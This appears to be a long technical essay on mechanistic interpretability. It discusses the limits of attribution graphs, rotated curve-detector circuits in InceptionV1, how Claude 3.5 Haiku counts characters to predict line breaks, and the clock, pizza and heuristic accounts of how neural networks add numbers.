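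One way to avoid this problem is to look at the weights between features, which are the same on every prompt if one leaves out the routes through attention. But millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games had no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 sampled features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together on those tokens.

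To filter these out, they multiply each weight by the source feature's average activation, counting tokens in proportion to how active the target feature is. For example, suppose the weight is 5 and the target is equally active on 100 tokens. If the source has an activation of 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest, its average is 1 and the connection scores 5. If the source is never active on those tokens, the connection scores 0. This filtering made the list for the games feature much easier to interpret.

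Scoring connections by whether features are active together also hides some important ones. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0 however important it is. Graphs for single prompts show only active features, so they miss features that have been switched off. Researchers found Haiku's "can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress, by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

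### Why the model looked there

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain them, and neither do the neuron circuits in Llama. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the whole mechanism, which is that an attention head picked out that word because it follows "Aunt".

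The omission is more serious for a multiple-choice question. Given three possible years for the end of the Second World War, Haiku chooses (B), 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate this separately, and found three features that are active on correct answers. They write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless.

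An attention score depends on both a query and a key, so one could attribute it to pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 features active at both positions, there are 55,225 possible pairs for a single score in one head. The reason for the attention may also be spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues left this problem for future work, and Kamath and colleagues took it up later in 2025 in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*. Fixed attention has remained common in later work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text, and computes its edges with the rest of the network frozen for each prompt.

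Error nodes cause a different kind of gap. They have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

### Who draws the boxes

When a diagram with a handful of boxes looks simpler than the 26-head circuit, much of that simplicity comes from the person who drew it. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features into boxes but found no method that worked for all the cases they needed. They also left out parts they considered necessary but boring, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain.

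For Gemma's version of the Dallas graph, the LessWrong post tested features on short sentences, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and used a program to group the features that responded in similar ways. The program's labels were sometimes better than the existing ones. One feature had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture", while the program labelled it "(texas) related", and the text that activated it most was a Texas government document.

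A second score measures the share of each graph's influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features. It was 0.72 for the pruned Dallas graph and 0.57 after the author kept only the grouped features, so about 43% of the influence in the grouped version passes through something a reader can't see. Completeness fell less, from 0.90 to 0.83.

A misleading set of boxes would get about the same two scores as a sensible one. When the author grouped the same 172 features of the Michael Jordan graph in three different ways, the scores barely changed, because they depend on which features are in the diagram and hardly at all on how they are grouped.

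### Two hours for one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of their method, and they call it hard to quantify. The examples in their paper come from the successful quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

They also say that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting experiments. The LessWrong post quotes a similar figure, about two hours per prompt for an experienced user, from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these graphs. Beginners take longer, and the post's author describes printing out activations and annotating them by hand over several days. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a success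 rate of one in four means about eight hours of work for each satisfying account.

That is much faster than the work on the 26 heads, but someone has to train the CLT first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model with a larger set of features.

Anthropic released tools for making these graphs on open models in May 2025. Later projects have applied them more widely, but the graphs still need a skilled reader. In the vision-language study, human experts work out the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, acknowledges that a graph is useful only if its features correspond to meaningful concepts.

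Deciding in advance what would count against a reading may be the most useful change. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, and steering those features changed the word that ended it. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the CLT lacks the right features. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the paper that accompanies the LessWrong post, Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling something a plan in their later study of rhyming. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect what the model writes. A graph can suggest where to look for both, but finding a "rabbit"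 node satisfies only the first condition.

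## Large circuits that follow one rule, in curve detection and line-break counting

Someone has to sort an attribution graph's nodes into groups before a reader can understand it. Some circuits need less of this work because many of their units are copies of one unit with a small change, such as a rotation, and the connections change in the same way. A reader who understands one copy can predict the rest, as with the toy clock whose 24 edges all mean "add one". Researchers have closely studied two real circuits of this kind, one in an image classifier and one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

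### Ten neurons that share a circle

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each neuron responds to curved lines and edges at one orientation. As a curve rotates away from one neuron's orientation, that neuron's activation falls and its neighbour's rises, so the ten together cover the full circle. The work took months, though the team had expected it to take a week.

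The researchers tested the label "curve" in several ways. They drew artificial curves of many radii and orientations, and the best ones raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. One author also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. The patches with strong activations were reliably curves, but weak activations are far more common and harder to classify. Clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output, counting each activation in proportion to its size. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. Barely visible changes to a curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

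### One grid of weights, rotated

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 in this case. Each weight sets how much the earlier neuron's activation at one nearby position raises or lowers the later neuron's activation.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the grids of weights that connect simpler curve detectors in the previous layer to the ten in 3b. Between two detectors with the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The arcs rotate to match the angle the later neuron prefers.

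The rule is that the weights from neuron a to neuron b equal the weights from T(a) to T(b), where T replaces each neuron with its rotated copy. Apart from a rotation of the grid of weights, the connection depends only on the angle between the two neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* with four early and four late detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. Sixteen grids, with 400 weights in total, connect them. A reader who knows the rule needs only four grids, one for each possible angle between the two neurons, and can get the other twelve by rotation. With sixteen orientations in each layer, there would be 256 grids and the reader would need sixteen.

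*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced the circuit back towards the image. Filters that respond to edges at particular angles combine into lines and small curves, which combine into the ten curve detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, roughly fifty times the number of edges in the CodeLlama circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found hard to interpret. Its rotational symmetry reduces the number of weights a reader has to learn by a factor of about fifty, to about 1,000. That is still a lot, but most of them follow simple patterns like the arc.

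### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

To check that they understood the circuit, the researchers built their own. Olah wrote a small program that sets the weights of an empty network using only the rules, without copying any numbers from InceptionV1, and Cammarata extended it. The program sets the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researchers showed both networks artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built neurons responded approximately as those in InceptionV1 did, but they handled colour and texture less well.

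The curve circuit is simple if complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it, because somebody wrote a short program that builds a working version. If complexity is the number of edges, the circuit would be among the most complicated that anyone has claimed to understand.

The copy shows that the rule is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 follows the rule exactly. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't understand. The four detectors in the rotation example were also chosen for their clean weights. Olah and colleagues warn that one neuron in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a reader who assumes perfect symmetry would miss.

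### Gaps in the ring

People like symmetry and may see more of it than a network contains. The ten curve detectors, for example, are unevenly spaced around the circle, with wide gaps at two orientations where none of them responds strongly. *Curve Detectors* attributes this partly to other neurons that respond to curves at two very different angles and help fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found learned features for curves at several of the missing orientations. One of the two-angle neurons split mainly into three features, one for each angle and a third that responded to both. The third weakened as Gorton increased the penalty for having many features active, so it was probably a fault of the autoencoder. This suggests that the network's ring of curve detectors is more regular than it appears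 from the neurons alone. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without trying to show how general they are.

Olah and colleagues also tested the symmetry by building it into a new network, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network classified images very badly, since nobody had tuned it, but it learned recognisable versions of several families from InceptionV1, including the curve detectors. The researchers had found these families by eye, so this is some evidence that the families are real.

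Rotated copies are common in the network's early layers, but in the middle layers mirror-image pairs largely replace them, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. This makes sense for photographs, where curves appear at every angle but dogs are rarely upside down. A mirror pair only halves the work of understanding a family, while ten rotated copies cut it to a tenth.

### When to start a new line

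Haiku has the harder task of predicting line breaks in text that wraps at a fixed width, such as old emails and source code. Suppose the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. But a language model receives text as tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain. It has to work out the length of the current line, the width limit and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

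In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. Their attribution graph for the "aluminum" sentence shows the main steps. Some features track the number of characters so far in the line, and others track the line width. Together they activate features for the number of characters remaining, which combine with features for the next word to predict a line break.

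The researchers looked for every feature that tracks the number of characters so far in the line and found ten. Each is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 or about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. The curve detectors represent angle in much the same way.

### A curved path through six dimensions

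Because neighbouring features overlap smoothly, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the ten features were samples from something continuous. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens at each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points in a high-dimensional space. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these points, and within those six the points formed a twisting curve, roughly a helix. The ten features sit along this curve. They call such a curve a manifold.

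A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps 150 counts distinguishable while the activations all stay about the same size. A straight line would be simpler, but the model would have to make the activation for 150 far larger than the activation for 1, or else put neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions.

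The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at each line break. An attention head scores the match between query and key with a dot product, and its weights can rotate one of them first.

In a simplified version, a count of i sits on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k sits at 2k degrees. If the head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the score is the cosine of 2(k − i) − 10 degrees. This is highest when k − i = 5, that is, when five characters remain. The same rotation works whether the line is 50 characters wide or 130. On a straight line, the score would be the product of two numbers, which doesn't peak at any particular difference.

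The circle also shows why Haiku needs more than two dimensions. With eight characters remaining, the cosine is 0.995, close to the maximum of 1, so the score would hardly distinguish eight from five. Extra dimensions allow extra bends, which make the score fall off faster.

### Several heads and one decision

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that compare the current line's length with the line width, each of which the model represents as a curve. The heads rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so they attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head can't measure the remaining distance precisely, and one of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. But several heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their combined output has a distinct value for each distance. After finding the first head,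 the researchers predicted that there would be others, because its output lay almost on a straight line and couldn't by itself have produced the curve they saw later in the model.

To decide whether to break the line, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors gives a point on a plane, where a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model mispredicts the next word.

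The counting step is the least tidy, and Gurnee and colleagues call it the most complicated mechanism they studied. Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The output is roughly the number of tokens times four, the typical token length, with a correction for unusually long or short ones. The heads switch over at different points, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate. The heads share a scheme, but a reader has to learn each one's settings separately.

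### Changing the count

Removing the directions that hold the character count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then changed the count for the "aluminum" sentence by subtracting the average activation for the true count in three early layers and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing the activations along only the six directions was enough. A similar change to the number of characters remaining also worked.

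The researchers also used their knowledge of the heads to trick the model. In other kinds of text, some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of changes to code, where counting might need to start again. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" sentence, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. Most lowered the probability of a break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the few that lowered it a lot were mostly code symbols. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more.

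Understanding the mechanism led someone to this surprising mistake, as it did with the long nested lists that caused errors in the bracket circuit. But the discovery came from knowing which heads do the counting and where else they attend, not from the shape of the curve.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten features describe the character count completely, apart from the usual reconstruction error, and that one can also describe what the heads do as interactions between features. The description of the heads is long, though. If the line width also had ten features, each head would have 100 pairs to list, or 300 across three heads. The geometric account replaces each head's list with a rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complexity that remains if one stops at the longer account.

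The rotation also explains why the same head works at any line width and why there have to be several heads, which is hard to see from 300 separate numbers. Each number would be correct, but someone could learn them all without noticing that they shift together.

But the researchers couldn't have started with the geometry. They first tried to find the mechanism by testing the model's activations for quantities they had guessed, and they guessed wrong. From the features, they learned that the model keeps the line width separate from the character count and stores the width only at line breaks. The features were confusing too. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers couldn't tell how they differed by reading the text that activated them. They had to run the features on text with known widths to see the differences.

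### Is the curve really there?

A helix in a plot is weaker evidence than it looks. The plots use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When points change smoothly along a sequence, this analysis tends to produce wave-like curves, whatever process generated the points. I therefore put more weight on the interventions. The features offer some independent support, since autoencoder-like dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges.

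The single curve is also an approximation. In one example, three features were active at counts of about 20 to 45. One responded at every line width, another responded more on wide lines, and the third responded more near the end of the line. The researchers averaged over all widths to draw the curve, which hides such differences.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at T-Tech looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested whether a linear formula could recover the character count from each layer's activations. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 when the formula does no better than always guessing the average.

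| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² for the count | Layer with the best fit | Variation in the top three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The models that are good at the task have a smooth curve, while GPT-2's is much messier. Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2 model despite being smaller, which T-Tech attributes to differences in training data. Unlike in Haiku, the count is clearest in later layers, and three directions are usually enough where Haiku used six. T-Tech also found features that peak at positions across almost the whole line, but the automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible while failing to mention that the features track position.

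T-Tech's tests are correlational, and because every line had the same width, they don't show how the models compare the count with the width. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) adds an intervention in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top three directions at layer 5, where T-Tech also found the clearest signal in that model, sharply increased line-break errors at every width tested.

### Quantities without a curve

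Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tried the approach on four other quantities in two Gemma models and one Qwen model: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. A clean curve with overlapping features appeared only when the model could get the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or work out the meaning of the text, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in the Qwen model than in the Gemma models.

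Their distinction doesn't explain the line-break result, because counting the characters in a line also means adding up many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is clean because models train on a great deal of wrapped text and become very good at handling it. Neither explanation has much support yet, so it is hard to predict which other tasks will have a simple geometry.

Both circuits also concern a quantity that a researcher can name in advance and vary at will, the angle of a curve in one case and the line width of a text in the other. It is much less clear what one would vary in the Dallas question, where the middle step is Texas and no rotation turns Texas into California. Part of the line-break graph has the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues explained geometrically whether the next word fits, but they relied on individual features to explain why that word was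 "aluminum".

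## Two kinds of explanation for how networks add numbers

Haiku compares the length of a line with its width by rotating one curve onto another, and rotation can also add numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

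The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right, so by then it must have learned a general method.

### Adding by rotation

The method places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that a sits at the angle wa. Nanda and colleagues call k/113 a frequency, and the network uses five of them, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one it does the following:

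1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of activations, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these to get the angle of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, the network can store them as weights.

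The network then adds the results for the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, including 0, so the correct answer gets the highest total. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because 150 and 37 are the same point on the circle.

Take a = 100, b = 50 and k = 14. Since 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is 12 × 113 + 44, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°. The number 50 sits at 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°. The identities give

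cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

which is the point at 210.3°. The answer 37 sits at 66/113 of a turn, also 210.3°, so its score is 0.864² + 0.504² = 1.

One frequency isn't enough to pick out 37. The answer 45 is eight away, and 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate them:

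| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If all five frequencies count equally, 53 and 21 are the closest rivals to 37, and every other answer has a lower total.

### Deleting the other frequencies

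If the formula is right, the network should need only these five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed each frequency in turn from the network's output. Removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, and removing any other did no harm. When they kept only the components the formula uses, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was making its answers slightly worse.

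They did a similar test on the neurons. The formula needs only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Deleting them instead raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same formula with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

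None of this shows up as a short list of neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each follow a wave pattern in a and b at a single frequency, and 44 of those share k = 14. Nanda and colleagues didn't look for the smallest set that could do the task, but all five frequencies matter and each has many neurons, so a circuit of original neurons would probably be long. The formula is short by comparison. There are 56 possible frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same cosine, and choosing five of them takes about 22 bits. The trigonometry is the same for all five.

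The neurons have correct labels, such as "a wave with k = 14", but a person would have to know to look for waves to find them. Even with all 433 labels, a reader would still need the trigonometric identities to see why the waves add up to the right answer.

### The pizza algorithm

Later researchers call this method the clock. It has to multiply one number by another, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and asked what happens when attention is constant and so cannot multiply in this way.

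Such a network can still average the two points. The point midway between a and b lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the line's direction depends only on a + b. Lines for different sums cut the circle into slices, so the network can work out the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. For one frequency, the score of answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which creates a weakness the clock doesn't have. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network using this method needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

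Zhong and colleagues reduced each network's embedding to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 75%. With only one circle, that network got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b, as expected from the pizza method's weakness. Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks learned neither.

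Both methods begin with numbers on a circle, so finding the circle in the embedding isn't enough to tell which one a network uses. Different networks have learned different procedures for the same task, and a person can state each procedure. In the XOR case, by contrast, many circuits fit a single network.

### A rectangle for each neuron

The midpoint of a and b lies at half the angle of a + b, so the pizza network has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every input to check that the MLP layer does this, but the check doesn't show how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer does it in networks with constant attention.

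Write θ for the angle w(a+b). Apart from a scale factor that depends on a − b, a typical neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)), where φ is a fixed offset that differs between neurons. The neuron changes the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The offset in its output is therefore twice the offset in its input. If there are neurons all around the circle, adding them up approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

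∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(θ − wc)

The right-hand side is the clock's score again, so the sum is highest at the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The neuron's offset and weights set the rectangle's position and width, respectively.

For the four frequencies in their main network, the sum of rectangles missed the true integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also derived a limit on the error from the weights alone. That limit was 48% to 70%, which is loose, but it holds for every input. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency. Within those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

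As with the rotated curve detectors, a reader of this explanation learns what one neuron does and how the others differ from it, without having to go through all 512 one by one.

The clock formula fits the complete outputs of Yip and colleagues' main network better than the pizza formula does, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which compensates for the pairs of inputs that lie opposite each other. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that the network used the clock method.

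### Three thousand simple patterns

These networks only add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, also use a single method. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 - 68 =".

The units of their first circuit are attention heads and MLP layers. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, but it explains as little about how the model computes the answer as the greater-than circuit does when its MLP layers aren't analyzed.

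So they ranked the neurons by how much each one affected the answer, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. That makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each of the four operations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for one operation are not important for the others.

Many of these neurons have a simple pattern. One in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Others depend on a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even. Together, such patterns could give an exact answer. For example, if one neuron promotes 150 to 180 for 226 − 68, another promotes 140 to 165, and a third promotes numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three promote.

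Nikankin and colleagues looked through the patterns and wrote down categories, then used a program to sort the neurons. For each neuron and category, the program compared the problems on which the neuron contributes most to the right answer with the problems the category predicts, and assigned the label if the overlap was above 60%. Of the 3,200 neurons, 91% got at least one label. With this threshold, a label can be wrong on a substantial share of a neuron's problems, and the researchers acknowledge that their categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

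Two causal tests supported the labels. Ablating all the neurons in a category lowered accuracy on problems that fit the category by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Ablating the neurons whose labels matched a given problem also hurt performance far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose labels didn't match.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studies have no single procedure for arithmetic and instead use a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rules that each push the output slightly toward the right answer.

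### Votes that a reader can't count

Even if adding up votes counts as a procedure, a person can't use it to predict the model's answers. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems with few matching neurons, but when they compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. The relevant difference was in how strongly the neurons pushed, and it was slight. Someone who knew all 3,200 labels would still have to add up the contributions to find out whether the model can do 226 − 68.

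As with the regression on 10,000 variables, knowing the parts isn't enough. But for the modular network, a person with a calculator can get the answer from the formula without looking at any neurons.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did find something like the clock in language models. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent a number partly by its position along a straight line and partly by its position on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Going round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix. The representation takes nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle.

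The circles work together like the frequencies of the modular network. Neighbouring numbers are almost in the same place on the circle with period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. If the four circles counted equally, the sum 36 + 59 would give 95 a score of 4.0, 94 a score of 1.1 and 85 a score of 3.8. The tens digit is the hardest to determine, because 95 and 85 differ only on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles with longer periods are larger in the model, which should help distinguish them.

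The researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum and replacing the activations for its first number with the helix's approximation of the activations for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for an approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable parameters doesn't by itself explain the result.

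The paper then proposes that GPT-J adds with a "clock" algorithm. In this account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers turn that into an answer. GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts using only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. The inputs to these neurons are mostly waves with the same four periods as the helices.

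Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the model multiplies sines and cosines, and they say they don't know how it gets from the first two helices to the third. They also acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods in use. Llama relies less on the helix for a + b than the other two models do.

### 36 + 59 in Haiku

In Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found three kinds of features. Some respond to a property of one input number. Others work like entries in a lookup table, such as the entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The rest describe the sum, for example as roughly 92. *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the research, points out that the features also differ in precision, with some concerning only the last digit, some an exact range and some a rough one.

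The last digit and the rough size of the sum together determine the answer. Six plus nine ends in 5, and the number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. A reader can follow the graph as a short, ordered procedure, which the bag of heuristics doesn't provide. But the graph covers only one sum. For 47 + 38, a reader would expect the model to use another lookup feature, for 7 and 8, and would need to confirm that it has one.

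### Where the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that about 1% of the neurons are responsible for most of the models' ability to add. Much of their disagreement is about how to describe those neurons. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 is active when the sum ends in certain digits, and one that reads the circle with period 100 is active over a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues would call these neurons heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call them parts of a clock. Sorting neurons by their activation patterns can't show which description is right, because both predict the same patterns.

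The two explanations differ on whether the model computes a + b once and then reads the result in many ways. An unordered bag of heuristics has no such stage, although Nikankin and colleagues also describe neurons that respond to one number and pass information to later layers. The evidence for the stage is fairly good. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix for a + b, which uses nine numbers, describes the activations at the last position better than 27 directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible.

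The lookup features in Haiku suggest how both could be right. A neuron that takes the finished sum a + b as input should respond to 7 + 8 as well as to 6 + 9, since both sums end in 5, whereas a lookup feature responds to only one of them. Many such lookups could supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. The model would then represent numbers in a regular way but compute their sums in an irregular way. This is only a guess, because none of these papers tests it and Haiku is a different model.

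The helix may also apply mainly to addition. It did well on subtraction and on telling odd numbers from even ones, but it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four operations, so the helix may leave out some of what they found.

We can't use accuracy to choose between them either. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the model's mistakes with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a network that runs the clock algorithm imprecisely would also make mistakes. GPT-J, the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the clock most closely, gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

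### Sparse in which basis

A basis is a choice of axes for describing activations. Neurons are one choice, and the sines and cosines of the inputs are another, known as the Fourier basis. In the Fourier basis, the modular network becomes a small graph. Each frequency has four inputs and two intermediate values, and each intermediate value depends on all four inputs, so the five frequencies give 30 units and 40 edges before the final scores. Nanda and colleagues found that training made the network sparser in this basis, with the weights becoming concentrated on fewer frequencies at about the time the network stopped relying on memorised answers.

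Sparsity can return after a change of basis, but that alone shows little, because any single list of activations is sparse in a basis whose first axis passes through it. The new basis must also be short to describe and work for inputs that weren't used to choose it. The Fourier basis for modular addition meets both conditions, since one formula defines it for every input. It is less clear that the helix does, since Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the data and added 100 partly because people count in tens.

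A drawing of the small graph also leaves out what happens inside each edge. The edges into an intermediate value stand for a multiplication, which the network approximates with dozens of neurons. Yip and colleagues had to explain this approximation separately for the pizza networks.

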